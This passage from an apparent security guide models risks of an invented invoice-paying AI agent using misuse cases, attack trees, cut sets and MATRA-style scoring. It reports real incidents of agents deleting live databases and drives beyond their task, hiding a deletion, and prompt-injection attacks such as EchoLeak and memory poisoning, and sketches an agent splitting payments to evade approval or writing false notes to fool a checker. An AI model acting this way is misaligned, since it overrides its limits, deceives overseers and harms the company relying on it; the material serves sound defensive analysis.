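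The permissions table helps less with actions on the wrong object. *OWASP ASI02*, a guide by the security company Adversa AI, reports that a developer asked Google's coding assistant in December 2025 to clear a project's cache, and it deleted the entire drive. No attacker was involved. The invoice agent needs permission to pay every supplier in the register, so if it confuses two suppliers with similar names, it will pay the wrong one without exceeding its permissions.

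The first entry on OWASP's list concerns agents that obey text in their input. The announcement's example is EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. As Sotiropoulos describes it, an attacker sends an email with hidden instructions. When the user later asks for a summary of the conversation, the assistant also sends earlier messages and attachments to the attacker. The user doesn't have to click on anything. Sotiropoulos also describes an attack on Google's Gemini in which planted text entered the model's long-term memory and influenced its behaviour weeks later. An analyst should therefore ask whether the invoice agent could obey text planted in its notes on suppliers, as well as in incoming emails.

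Security engineers call an agent a confused deputy when it uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. In an example from Sotiropoulos, a coding assistant accidentally passes a powerful credential to a less privileged agent, and an attacker gets the second agent to make a private code repository public. The invoice agent can read purchase orders and email anyone, so a salesperson without access to purchase orders might obtain copies by emailing a request to the invoice mailbox.

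Omissions are easy to miss in this kind of analysis because they require no permission, and none of OWASP's ten entries is mainly about them. In the Replit case, the agent did not report that it had deleted the database. One of Sager and Hochuli's consultants raised the human equivalent, staff who avoid their tasks. If an invoice doesn't match its purchase order and the agent fails to email the supplier, the permissions table would not reveal the problem. The analyst has to go through what each step is supposed to produce and ask what would happen if it never arrived.

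False reports matter most where a person relies on them. In another of Sotiropoulos's examples, which closely resembles the invoice process, an assistant tells a finance employee that it has verified the policy requirements and that a supplier payment is therefore safe. A false entry in the assistant's memory has influenced the check, and the employee approves a fraudulent payment. In the invented company, the finance officer sees payments and invoices but not purchase orders, so if the agent wrongly records in step 2 that an invoice matches its purchase order, the officer cannot easily find out.

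Many of these examples involve coding agents, which can often run almost any command on a computer. *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, a Help Net Security article, covers OWASP's 2026 report on the state of agent security, which links real incidents or known flaws to nearly every category of risk. Coding agents also make up 28 of the 53 agent projects that OWASP tracks. An invoice agent with a few narrow tools can't delete a drive, but it can still misunderstand which object a request refers to. The examples are therefore better evidence for the kinds of mistake to expect than for how often a payment agent will make them or how much damage they will do.

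It makes more sense to record a compromised component once for the whole agent than at every step. In March 2026, attackers placed a backdoor in LiteLLM, a package that many agent frameworks use to communicate with language models. Help Net Security reports that the compromised package was downloaded nearly 47,000 times in the three hours before its removal. An agent that installed it could have misbehaved at any step and in any of the six ways.

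### A full misuse case for step 3

The agent performs four steps of the invoice process, so the six questions produce 24 combinations. The analyst can dismiss many of them in a sentence but should record the reason. In the insurance trial, von der Assen and colleagues documented each filtering decision so that the company could review it later. Reasons that concern an agent can soon become outdated. For example, "The agent has no tool for this" stops being true when a developer adds the tool.

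Step 3, in which the agent handles changes to suppliers' bank details, is worth describing in full because the agent has a permission there that it does not need. The description below follows Sindre and Opdahl's template but replaces the misuser's profile with a list of possible origins of the misuse.

| Field | Misuse case |
|---|---|
| Name | Unchecked change to a supplier's bank details |
| Activity threatened | Paying suppliers into their own accounts |
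| Insider | The AI agent, using its own account |
| Vulnerability | The agent can edit existing register entries directly. The process does not depend on this. |
| Possible origins | A mistake by the agent; instructions in an email or in the agent's notes; a request from an employee with no authority over bank details; an aim of the agent's own |
| Conditions | The supplier is already in the register, and one of the agent's tools can make the edit |
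| Main sequence | (a) The agent enters a new account number directly in the register instead of submitting a change request. (b) The checker receives nothing to review. (c) A genuine invoice arrives from the supplier, and the agent prepares a payment to the new account. (d) The payment is below €5,000, so the bank's system releases it. |
| Harm | The company loses the money and still owes it to the supplier |
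| Trace | The register contains a change with no matching change request |
| Mitigation | Remove the agent's permission to edit existing entries |

In Røstad's notation, the agent is a grey figure and "edit the register directly" is a grey oval. The misuse case exploits that oval and threatens the payment of suppliers. If the sequence began with a fraudulent email, the diagram also needs an outside attacker.

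In one variant, the payment is €5,000 or more, so the finance officer also has to approve it. The invoice is genuine and the amount is correct, so the officer would notice the problem only by comparing account numbers, and only if the invoice shows the supplier's real one. In another variant, a supplier makes a genuine request and the agent applies it to a different supplier with a similar name, so one supplier receives another's money even though nobody attempted fraud.

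The suggested mitigation would stop all of these as long as the checker notices when a request is wrong. It would not stop an agent that submits a change request properly but adds a false note that the supplier has confirmed the new account by telephone. The agent needs only the permission from step 3, and the fraud succeeds if the checker believes the note. This should be a separate misuse case because it exploits the checker's reliance on the agent and requires a different mitigation.

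Omission needs its own entry too. Suppose a supplier writes that it has closed its old account, but the agent never submits a change request. The checker again has nothing to review, and the next payment goes to the closed account. Removing permissions from the agent would not prevent this.

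## Deriving attack trees and counting who must fail

The misuse cases for step 3 describe several ways to send a supplier's money to the wrong account. Some need only the agent, and others also need the checker or the finance officer to let something through. To judge how well the process protects the money, an analyst has to work out who must fail in each case. Misuse cases are poorly suited to this, so the analyst next turns them into attack trees.

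### Why trees come after misuse cases

In *Eliciting security requirements with misuse cases* (2005), Sindre and Opdahl note that their notation can express the OR of an attack tree but has no explicit counterpart to AND. It expresses OR by placing several specific misuse cases under a general one, such as obtaining a password. A misuse case may still imply AND through its preconditions or through other misuse cases that it includes. The lack of an explicit AND is a problem for counting, because a safeguard usually appears in a tree as one more event that has to happen before the harm occurs.

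Attack trees may also help people think of more threats. In *Experimental comparison of attack trees and misuse cases for security threat identification* (Opdahl and Sindre, 2009), students tended to find more threats with attack trees than with misuse cases. According to a doctoral thesis by Labunets, the students had ten minutes of training in each technique and 30 minutes to find threats with one of them. They handed in diagrams, with short written explanations where necessary.

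Half an hour with students is weak evidence about professional work, so Karpati, Redda and colleagues (2014) repeated the comparison with practitioners in their workplace in *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting*. According to Labunets, the practitioners could read the material four days in advance, had a 90-minute introduction and spent about two hours on the task. They also tended to find more threats with attack trees, but they were more likely to find threats from earlier stages of development with misuse cases, so Karpati and colleagues recommend using the two together.

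The advantage of attack trees is uncertain. *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability* (2025) cites both studies as finding that attack trees allow better analysis, but Mbaka and Tuma (2024) note in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat validation* that the difference among practitioners was not statistically significant.

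A higher count may also include weaker threats. Labunets reviewed comparable experiments and found that only one by other researchers had evaluated the quality of participants' results. In one of Labunets's own experiments, 28 students identified more threats with a diagram-based method than with a text-based one. In another, with 29 students, a different text-based method did better than diagrams once the analysis took quality into account.

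The lack of an AND in misuse cases is therefore a better reason to draw trees than the experiments are. *Combining Misuse Cases with Attack Trees and Security Activity Models* (2010) proposes linking the two, with a misuse case diagram for the overview and an attack tree for the details of each threat. Each misuse case then becomes the root of its own tree. In the invoice process, several misuse cases end in the same loss and share some events, so it is easier to put the loss at the root and use the misuse cases as branches.

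### Minimal cut sets

Even a small tree can contain many routes to the harm at its root. Safety engineers list these routes as cut sets, which are sets of events that together are enough to cause the harm. A cut set is minimal if the remaining events are not enough once any one is removed.

Schneier's safe example shows the difference between a cut set and a minimal cut set. Picking the lock is enough to open the safe, so it is a minimal cut set by itself. Another minimal cut set has two events, the owner saying the combination aloud and the thief listening, because neither is enough alone. Picking the lock while the owner says the combination aloud is also a cut set, but it isn't minimal because picking the lock is already enough.

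A minimal cut set with one event is a single point of failure. Larger sets usually require at least one safeguard to fail as well.

The calculation uses Boolean algebra, in which AND distributes over OR as multiplication distributes over addition. The analyst writes the tree as a formula, multiplies it out into a list of AND combinations joined by OR, and deletes any combination that contains a smaller one. For example, "A AND (B OR C)" becomes "(A AND B) OR (A AND C)", which gives the minimal cut sets {A, B} and {A, C}.

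Some fault trees also have NOT gates, for harms that depend on something not happening. In *A Systematic Process-Model-Based Approach for Synthesizing Attacks and Evaluating Them*, Phan, Avrunin and colleagues therefore allow cut sets to contain negated events as well as ordinary ones.

### Counting votes in Yolo County

Bishop and colleagues applied this to vote counting in Yolo County, California. Each precinct sends its ballots to a central office with a cover sheet listing how many ballots it received and used. Officials count the ballots, compare the number with the cover sheet, scan the ballots and check the resulting tallies. If they find a discrepancy, they rescan the ballots or count the votes by hand. After finishing all the precincts, they recount 1% of the ballots by hand as a random audit and then report the totals to California's Secretary of State.

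The harm at the root of the tree was that wrong final totals reach the reporting step. The software generated the fault tree from the process model, using the order of the steps and the artefacts that pass between them. A total can be wrong because a step produced it incorrectly or because an earlier step supplied a wrong artefact, and the error lasts only if the later checks raise no alarm. The software then calculated 12 minimal cut sets, of which Bishop and colleagues print three:

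| Number of events | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 1 | The recount produces a wrong total |
| 2 | The rescan produces wrong tallies; the random audit raises no alarm |
| 3 | The first scan produces wrong tallies; the check of the tallies raises no alarm; the random audit raises no alarm |

The next step replaces each event with the people or machines able to perform it. If one person or machine can perform every event in a set, that insider can cause the harm alone. Otherwise, several insiders have to collude.

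The set with two events shows why this step is necessary. The model lets one official do both the rescan and the audit, so one dishonest person is enough. Requiring different officials for the two tasks would raise the number to two.

The answer also depends on how detailed the model is. The recount is the only single point of failure among the three sets, but the model assigns it to both an election official and an observer and does not break it into smaller steps. Bishop and colleagues say the recount needs to be modelled in more detail before anyone can tell how an attack on it would work. A more detailed model might show that both the official and the observer have to fail.

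A check can raise no alarm even when the person doing it makes no mistake. The audit covers only a sample, so the officials may never look at the ballots that someone rescanned dishonestly. In that case, only the rescan has to go wrong for the attack to succeed. If the audit does include those ballots, whoever compares the results also has to stay silent. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that their cut set doesn't distinguish between these cases.

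Phan and colleagues found a more extreme example in the same county's process for issuing ballots. They wanted to analyse how an unqualified voter could receive a regular ballot. Their software produced a tree with more than 100 nodes and 11 minimal cut sets, each with two to four events. Only five of the sets concerned that harm. Five others described a qualified voter failing to get a regular ballot, because the software could express the harm only as "the ballot is wrong". The last involved an incorrect voting roll.

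One set had four events: the official receives a wrong name, and three later steps produce no objection. The process is less well protected than this suggests, because if an impostor gives the name of a registered voter who hasn't voted yet, all three steps work as designed and no official has to do anything wrong. If the real voter has already voted, officials must overlook the mark beside the name, deliberately or by mistake. The same four events can therefore involve a lone outsider, an outsider with accomplices, or an outsider who benefits from careless officials.

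Phan and colleagues used experts to tell these possibilities apart. They also modelled the impostor's plan as a process, ran it alongside the election model in software, and confirmed that it could succeed. The plan could no longer succeed after they added another proof of identity, such as a secret PIN.

The election work shows that software can derive attack trees from a detailed process model and that the results can point to real weaknesses. It does not show how many of the attacks insiders attempt would appear in such a tree, and Bishop and colleagues write that the effectiveness of their approach "remains to be seen".

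### One insider or several

Bishop and colleagues classify attacks by the number of insiders and artefacts involved. In a single-insider, single-artefact sabotage attack, one insider acting alone corrupts one artefact. If someone else must verify that artefact every time, the attack becomes a multiple-insider one, because the verifier has to take part.

They use corresponding classes for leaks. In a version of the election process based on the two Ohio lists, one official receives both lists when reconciling the records, which allows a single-insider, multiple-artefact leak.

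Fault trees suit sabotage better than leaks because they start from an artefact that is wrong. A tree about misdirected payments would not help the invented company spot the risk of a salesperson getting the agent to send out confidential purchase orders. To find leaks, Bishop and colleagues suggest using software to search the possible paths through a process for suspicious combinations of access.

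Bishop and colleagues count insiders to help make a successful attack cost the attacker more than it gains. They assume, without measuring it, that an attack becomes more difficult, and presumably more expensive, as more people have to collude.

The assumption is reasonable for human staff, because a dishonest employee has to find a willing colleague, share the proceeds and hope the colleague never tells anyone. It is less reasonable when the other person doesn't have to be willing. A checker who believes a false note lets the attack through without knowing about it or asking for money.

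An analyst should therefore keep the number of parties who must fail separate from the number who must collude. The cut sets and the list of performers give only the first number, and the second may be much lower. With AI agents, it is also unclear whether two agents built on the same language model should count as two parties.

### The invoice tree

Suppose the invented company has removed the agent's permission to edit existing entries in the supplier register. Any change to a supplier's bank details now has to go through the checker. The harm at the root of the attack tree is that the company pays an invoice of €5,000 or more into the wrong account.

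The payment form has a field for the account number, which the agent is supposed to copy from the register. The software checks that the supplier is in the register but not that the number matches. Five events are enough for a first tree:

| Event | What happens | Performer |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | In step 3, the agent records wrong bank details in a change request | AI agent |
| c1 | In step 6, the checker passes the wrong details | Checker |
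| a2 | In step 4, the agent enters an account number that differs from the register | AI agent |
| b1 | In step 5, the finance officer approves the payment | Finance officer |
| b2 | In step 4, the agent splits the payment into sums below €5,000 | AI agent |

The money goes astray only if a wrong account number gets into the payment and the payment then gets past the approval rule. The wrong number can come from the register, if a1 and c1 both happen, or directly from the agent, if a2 happens. The payment gets past the rule if the officer approves it or if the agent splits it. As a formula:

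Harm = (b1 OR b2) AND ((a1 AND c1) OR a2)

Multiplying this out gives four combinations:

Harm = (a1 AND c1 AND b1) OR (a1 AND c1 AND b2) OR (a2 AND b1) OR (a2 AND b2)

None of them contains another, so all four are minimal cut sets. The next table replaces the events with their performers.

| Minimal cut set | Who must fail | Number of parties |
|---|---|---|
| {a1, c1, b1} | Agent, checker and finance officer | 3 |
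| {a1, c1, b2} | Agent and checker | 2 |
| {a2, b1} | Agent and finance officer | 2 |
| {a2, b2} | Agent | 1 |

The tree has no single point of failure, since every set contains at least two events. But the agent can complete {a2, b2} alone. It enters a different account number, which the checker doesn't see because the register hasn't changed. It also splits the payment into parts that the bank's system releases automatically, so the finance officer has nothing to approve.

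A single decision may cause both events. Someone could write on an invoice that the supplier now accepts payment only in two instalments and to a new account. An agent that obeyed this prompt injection would cause a2 and b2 together. Bishop and colleagues assume that the inputs to an AND gate are independent, which is hard to justify when one agent performs both events in the same step. The assumption also affects any likelihoods assigned to the branches.

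The other sets give the company more protection, but not necessarily as much as the number of parties suggests, because a second party can fail without colluding. In {a1, c1, b2}, the agent's false note about a telephone confirmation could persuade the checker. In {a2, b1}, the finance officer may have no genuine account number to compare with the payment.

The number of parties can also fall without any change to the tree. If the checker covers for the finance officer during a holiday, {a1, c1, b1} requires two parties instead of three. If the officer lets the agent use the officer's login, the agent can also complete {a2, b1} alone. An analyst has to update the list of performers whenever staffing or credentials change, even if the process diagram stays the same.

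The choice of root makes a considerable difference too. Payments below €5,000 need no approval, so for a smaller invoice the part of the formula with b1 and b2 disappears:

Harm = (a1 AND c1) OR a2

The minimal cut sets are now {a1, c1} and {a2}, so entering the wrong account number is a single point of failure. An agent that miscopies a digit could cause this loss without any attack, if the resulting number belongs to a real account. A company that analysed only its large payments would miss this, and many small losses could add up to a large one.

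In Bishop and colleagues' terms, {a2, b2} is a single-insider, single-artefact sabotage attack, because both events concern the payment. This classification applies whether or not the agent intended harm.

### Events nobody listed

The calculation of cut sets is exact, but only for the events in the tree. Suppose the administrator never actually removed the agent's permission to edit the register. The tree then needs another event, a3, in which the agent changes a supplier's bank details directly:

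Harm = (b1 OR b2) AND ((a1 AND c1) OR a2 OR a3)

This adds the minimal cut sets {a3, b1} and {a3, b2}, and the agent can complete the second alone. The company could have blocked a2 in the original tree, recalculated the cut sets and wrongly concluded that every remaining route needed at least two parties, and the calculation would not have revealed the error.

Generating the tree from a process model makes an analyst less likely to forget a step, but it doesn't help with permissions or behaviour that the model leaves out. Bishop and colleagues' software also covers only steps that produce a wrong artefact and checks that raise a false alarm or miss a real problem. They note that performers might also refuse or delay a step, which their analysis does not yet cover. None of the five events in the invoice tree covers an agent that never submits a supplier's genuine change request.

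An ordinary AND also does not record the order of events. If the checker passes wrong details a day after the company has paid an invoice, a1, c1 and b1 have all occurred, but that payment has still gone to the right account. The formula would count this as harm, so a tree can overstate the danger. Phan and colleagues needed a separate analysis of event order to find out whether an attack could succeed.

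Hand-drawn attack trees depend heavily on who draws them. Sonderen (2019), in *A Manual for Attack Trees*, attributes much of the variation to analysts' reliance on personal experience. Sonderen examined 60 published trees for common ways of dividing up an attack and turned these into a manual. People who used it found more attacks than they did with only basic instructions, which means that their first trees had left out attacks they were capable of finding.

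There is no agreed test for when an attack tree is complete. Mbaka and Tuma observe that threat analysis in general does not guarantee completeness, and that analysts often recheck the same material to reassure themselves that they have missed nothing important.

Language models can produce much larger trees, but size is not a good measure of completeness. *THREATFOREST* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon Web Services system that reads an application's source code, proposes threats and builds attack trees for them. On seven sample applications, it produced an average of 240 attack steps per application, compared with 87 when the same language model had to do everything in a single request.

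A panel of language models gave the system's trees an average score of 0.64 and the trees from the single request 0.59, on a scale where 0.5 meant acceptable and 0.75 meant good. The system produced almost three times as many steps, but its trees scored only slightly higher. Its automatic checks catch structural faults, such as a reference to a component that doesn't exist, but not plausible-sounding steps that nobody could carry out. Leo and colleagues did not measure how often the system produced such steps.

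The panel rated completeness without an independent list of real attacks to compare the trees with, so the evaluation can't show how many attacks the system missed. Newer language models than the one Leo and colleagues used would probably write better trees, but the same problem would remain. The system also starts from source code, and the invented company's finance department may have rules about who covers for whom that aren't in the code. These rules determine how many parties have to fail.

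For an AI agent, the analyst can partly check the tree against the permissions table by asking which event in the tree each permission could cause or make more likely. For example, the invoice agent can delete anything in the mailbox, but the tree contains no deletion event. If a supplier writes to say that it never asked for new bank details, the agent could delete the warning before the checker sees it. The agent can also email anyone, so it could write to the checker to "confirm" a false change. Both actions make c1 more likely and belong beneath it in the tree. The agent's permission to edit purchase orders is more relevant to paying false invoices, which needs a separate tree.

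## Scoring the branches and choosing controls

The cut sets for the invoice process show which combinations of failures would lose the company's money, but not how likely those failures are or how much damage they would do. A company that can't block every route needs to estimate both.

In *MATRA*, Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026) describe a way to produce one for systems with AI agents. They adapted the method from a risk assessment guide by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and tried it on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands, browse the web and send messages.

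### From data flows to a score

A MATRA analysis starts with a data flow diagram, which shows processes, data stores, outside parties and the boundaries between areas with different levels of trust. Unlike a BPMN diagram, it doesn't show the order of the work. The analyst uses it to list the assets that need protection. The OpenClaw analysis had seven, including the customer database, the stored passwords and the customers themselves, whom a hijacked agent could deceive with messages.

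The people responsible for the system then rate the impact of losing each asset's confidentiality, integrity or availability. "Low" means limited losses and a quick recovery, "Moderate" means noticeable losses and a recovery that takes effort, and "High" means major losses and a slow or impossible recovery. They give these ratings for each relevant threat source, meaning the person, system or accident that a threat comes from. Each serious outcome becomes an impact scenario and takes the highest rating given for any threat source.

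The scenario is the root of an attack tree. The objectives are beneath it, and all of them have to succeed for the harm to occur. Each objective has one or more techniques, such as prompt injection. Each technique has vectors, which are concrete routes through the system, such as instructions hidden in a support email.

For each vector, the analyst judges how well the threat source's skill matches what the vector requires and how likely the attempt is to succeed against the existing controls. A small matrix combines the two judgements into a likelihood rating. For example, a good skill match with a low chance of success gives a Moderate likelihood.

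To rate the likelihood of the whole scenario, the analyst first takes the highest rating of any vector within each objective, because an attacker will choose the easiest route. The analyst then takes the lowest of these ratings, because the attacker has to achieve every objective. Low, Moderate and High count as 1, 2 and 3, and the risk score is likelihood multiplied by impact.

Scores therefore run from 1 to 9, and a scenario with High impact scores at least 3. The scores only rank risks, so a fall from 9 to 3 doesn't mean the risk is a third of what it was.

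### A leak and an accident

Van hamme and colleagues modelled a developer who runs an online booking business alone. The developer gives OpenClaw instructions through the messaging app Telegram and lets it answer customers' emails. OpenClaw can run any command on the developer's computer and has full access to the live customer database.

In one scenario, a malicious customer sends a support email with hidden instructions in an attachment. The agent follows the instructions, looks up other customers' records and sends the records to the attacker. The two objectives are manipulating the agent and getting the data out.

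One control is to run the agent's commands in a sandbox, here a container without network access. This stops the agent from uploading the records with a command. But its email tool runs outside the container, so it can still email them. It can also put the records into the web address of an image in its Telegram reply, and Telegram sends them out when it fetches the image. Either route is enough to keep the rating at High. The rating falls only if the developer also restricts who the agent can email and removes suspicious web addresses from its replies.

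The other scenario has no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent writes a database command that leaves out the word "unpaid" and cancels the paid ones too. Customers receive false cancellation notices and the payment system tries to issue refunds. A sandbox would not help, because the agent has to reach the database to do its job.

| Scenario and controls | Agent goes wrong | Harm follows | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
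|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak, no controls | High | High | High | High | 9 |
| Leak, sandbox | High | High | High | High | 9 |
| Leak, restricted recipients and cleaned output | High | Low | Low | High | 3 |
| Accident, no controls | Moderate | High | Moderate | High | 6 |
| Accident, read-only database role | Moderate | Low | Low | High | 3 |

None of these controls makes the agent less likely to go wrong. The agent has to read customers' emails, and Van hamme and colleagues argue that current defences can reduce prompt injection but not eliminate it. They therefore recommend limiting what a misled agent can do.

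The score doesn't account for the useful work a control blocks. A read-only role stops the agent from cancelling paid bookings, but it also stops it from cancelling the unpaid ones, which was its task. Van hamme and colleagues also suggest holding each change until a person confirms it. This keeps more of the automation, but the person has to notice that a condition is missing.

The accident's score also depends on a debatable choice to use the highest impact rating from any source. Accidental damage to the database's integrity is rated only Moderate, but the scenario gets a High impact rating because deliberate damage was rated High. With the accidental rating, the scores would be 4 and 2 instead of 6 and 3. An analyst who wants to compare accidents with attacks should give each its own impact rating.

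### The PocketOS deletion

The booking accident is invented, but a similar one happened in April 2026 at the software company PocketOS. According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a staging environment, a separate area for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway, using an access token it found elsewhere in the company's files.

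The volume held the live database. Jer Crane, the head of PocketOS, said in a statement quoted by the AI Incident Database that a single request deleted the database and its volume-level backups in nine seconds. He said the agent had acted "entirely on its own initiative".

Railway recovered the data. Abdelwahab gives the company's version of events in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token allowed access to everything in the customer's account. Railway also offers tokens limited to a single project or environment, but Abdelwahab concedes that the right choice was not obvious when creating a token. Deletions made through Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, while those made by software took effect immediately. Abdelwahab admits both weaknesses, though the post also promotes Railway's own tools for agents.

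A token restricted to the staging environment would have made the loss much less likely. Such a restriction follows the principle of least privilege, which is to give each party only the access its task requires. Nobody had given the agent this token for its task, so a list of an agent's permissions has to include any credentials it could find.

Railway's main remedy reduces impact instead. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that customers now also had 48 hours to undo deletions made by software. An agent is as likely as before to delete the wrong volume, but the customer can restore it. This matters because many such losses are permanent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reviewed 207 incidents and exploits involving agents and files. Of those with known recoverability, 40% involved data that nobody could fully restore.

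### Errors in the scoring rule

MATRA's rule is easy to apply, but it is a rough substitute for calculating probabilities. Suppose an objective has three independent routes, each with a 0.3 chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.66

Taking the highest rating gives 0.3, less than half the true figure of 0.66. The rule can also hide the benefit of a control. If the company blocks one of the three routes, the chance falls to 0.51, but the highest remaining rating is still 0.3. In the same way, the sandbox closed one way out for the data, but the score stayed at 9.

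When two events both have to happen, the error goes the other way. If each has a 0.3 chance and they are independent, the chance of both is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If one never happens without the other, the chance of both is 0.3. Taking the lowest rating is cautious because it gives the highest possible chance of both.

In the invoice process, one prompt injection could make the agent both enter a wrong account number and split the payment, so 0.3 may be about right for that pair. It is probably too high for a wrong account number that a finance officer then misses, unless the officer has no way to notice it.

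The two errors don't reliably cancel out. If harm requires two independent objectives, each with three independent routes at 0.3, the chance of harm is about 0.43. If one objective has only a single route, the chance is about 0.20. The rule gives 0.3 in both cases. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may underestimate risk when several moderate routes exist, and recommend looking at all the routes as well as the easiest one.

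Taking the highest rating makes most sense when somebody is choosing a route, because an attacker with time for one attempt will pick the best one and the others add little to the overall risk. With accidents, every possible error adds to the risk, since an agent that might confuse two suppliers, miscopy a digit or misread a date can go wrong in any of these ways. The rule is therefore least suitable when the agent itself is the source of the threat.

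A likelihood rating should always state the period it covers, because the chance of at least one error grows with the number of actions. An agent that gets one payment in 1,000 wrong might be rated Low for a single payment, but if it makes 1,000 payments a year and the errors are independent, there is a 63% chance of at least one wrong payment during the year.

### Adding defences to the tree

An attack-defence tree is an attack tree with controls attached to the events they hinder. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) builds three such trees for a hypothetical healthcare assistant based on a language model, and uses them to compare packages of controls by effect and cost.

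Nagaraja and Bahsi replace Low, Moderate and High with numbers from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the usual standard for rating software flaws. An event's exploitability depends on how close the attacker has to get, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a user has to act. For each event, they look up a similar published flaw and use its ratings. They take the highest value at an OR and the lowest at an AND, as in MATRA, and add the impact once at the root.

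A prompt injection that alters medical advice has an exploitability of 3.89, the highest the formula allows. Adding its impact of 3.60 and rounding up gives a score of 7.5 out of 10. A control lowers the score by changing one of the four factors. For example, strong login checks raise the privileges an attacker needs. Each control has a cost level from 1 to 4, which covers engineering, infrastructure, running costs and inconvenience to users.

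| Controls against prompt injection | Score | Cost levels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | – |
| Tie user sessions to known devices | 6.5 | 3 |
| Clean the input and separate it from instructions | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Protect every way of reaching the model's input | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Protect every way in and have a person approve high-impact actions | 5.3 | 2–4 |

Human approval has the highest cost level, yet adding it leaves the score at 5.3. Nagaraja and Bahsi see this as a strength because the method helps users avoid paying twice for the same reduction, though they still recommend approval as a last safeguard. But the score stays the same because the method takes the lowest value at an AND. If the approver's mistakes are independent of the other failures, adding approval makes harm less likely, as the fall from 0.3 to 0.09 showed.

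The scores are also poor at ranking threats before any controls are in place. Of the 15 branches Nagaraja and Bahsi scored, 13 received a 7.5, which they attribute largely to their assumption that attackers can easily reach the system over a network. They advise looking instead at how much a control changes the score. This measure still misses the benefit of logs and alerts, which don't make it harder for an attack to succeed but do speed up the response and reduce the loss. An analyst has to record that benefit separately.

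### When the agent is the threat source

All four factors in the healthcare scores describe an attacker's position or effort, as does MATRA's comparison of skills. If the invoice agent miscopies a digit, there is no attacker whose skill can be scored.

Motive is no more useful. MATRA uses it to decide which threat sources to analyse, but an accident has no motive, and an agent's role gives little indication of any aim of its own. An agent that did pursue its own aim would also have no clear place in MATRA's list of threat sources, which comes from NIST and consists of individuals, groups, organisations and states, plus accidents such as user error.

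For accidents, MATRA replaces skill with "inherent likelihood", the chance that the event occurs without anybody trying to cause it. The overall likelihood cannot exceed this rating. In the booking example, no control stopped the agent from writing a wrong command, so the ordinary matrix would have raised the likelihood to High. It stayed at Moderate because the agent was only moderately likely to write one. Van hamme and colleagues say that analysts should always include the accidental source when an agent can act without confirmation.

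They leave the rating to expert judgement and suggest that data could improve it. There is now plenty of evidence that agents cause harm without an attacker. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly reported events. Of these, 92 were failures with no adversary, and 87 of those did real harm. But Kumar and colleagues warn against turning such counts into failure rates, because nobody knows how many agents ran without an incident.

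In experiments, researchers can at least count the runs in which nothing went wrong. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 96 reported incidents in simulation, nearly all in two versions, one with the hazard that the report blamed and one without it. For the Replit deletion mentioned earlier, software tests used the live database in the hazardous version and a temporary one in the other.

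Five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of runs without it. For incidents in which the agent acted on the wrong object, such as the wrong file or amount, the rate was 17% to 21%. These rates come from situations that had already gone wrong once and still contained the hazard, so they are far too high to use as the chance of a mistake on an ordinary invoice.

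*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents did more than a harmless request called for, such as deleting a backup of passwords during a tidy-up. Across about 7,500 runs, the rate ranged from 0.2% to 27.7%, depending on the model and the program it ran in. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, overstepped in 1.1% of runs in one program and 27.7% in another. OpenHands, the only one of the four programs that asks before continuing, had the lowest rates, from 0.2% to 4.5%. Qu and colleagues selected scenarios that would tempt an incautious agent, so these rates don't measure how often agents overstep in everyday use.

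"Inherent" is therefore a slightly misleading word, because the likelihood depends heavily on the agent's surroundings. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, differences between the rebuilt situations explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between models explained only 2%. A company can't reuse another company's rating just because both agents use the same model, and it can often lower the likelihood by changing the process.

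### Controls for the invoice process

The company can start with least privilege, removing every permission that the agent holds but doesn't need. The agent could then no longer delete emails, edit purchase orders, email arbitrary addresses or create payments without an invoice. This would remove little automation. Staff would have to clear the mailbox now and then, and may have to handle replies to a supplier's new contact.

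But none of the five events in the invoice tree depends on a permission the agent could lose this way. The agent needs to submit changes to bank details (a1), enter account numbers (a2) and create payments, which it could split (b2). The other two events are the checker passing wrong details (c1) and the finance officer approving the payment (b1). So all four minimal cut sets remain, including {a2, b2}, which the agent can complete alone. To remove them, the company has to change the steps in the process.

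Splitting a payment works because the approval rule applies to each payment separately. Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in other checks on agents' tools, such as lists of forbidden actions and spending caps. With these checks in place, the model GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 3 of 144 sessions. When the harmful action took a different form to get past the check, the model caused harm in 7 of 69 sessions.

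A cumulative weekly limit per supplier closes this gap. The bank's system adds up the week's payments to each supplier and sends the officer any payment that brings the total to €5,000 or more. This removes b2:

Harm = b1 AND ((a1 AND c1) OR a2)

The minimal cut sets are now {a1, c1, b1} and {a2, b1}, so the agent can no longer cause the loss alone. The first instalment of a split payment could still go to the wrong account before the limit applies, and an agent could spread the instalments over several weeks. The bank's system should therefore also refer any part-payment of a large invoice to the officer.

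The control can delay payments, mainly to suppliers that send many small invoices. If a courier company sends ten invoices of €600 in a week, the ninth brings the total to €5,400, so the officer has to approve the last two. Those payments will wait if the officer is away.

To remove a2, the company can have the payment software copy the account number from the supplier register and take the field away from the agent. Only one minimal cut set is left:

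Harm = a1 AND c1 AND b1

The agent, the checker and the officer now all have to fail for the attack to succeed. The agent can no longer pay accounts outside the register, so if a supplier has sold its unpaid invoices to a finance company and wants the money sent there, the payment has to wait until the checker accepts a change request. Most invoices don't involve this, so the company loses very little automation after a one-off software change.

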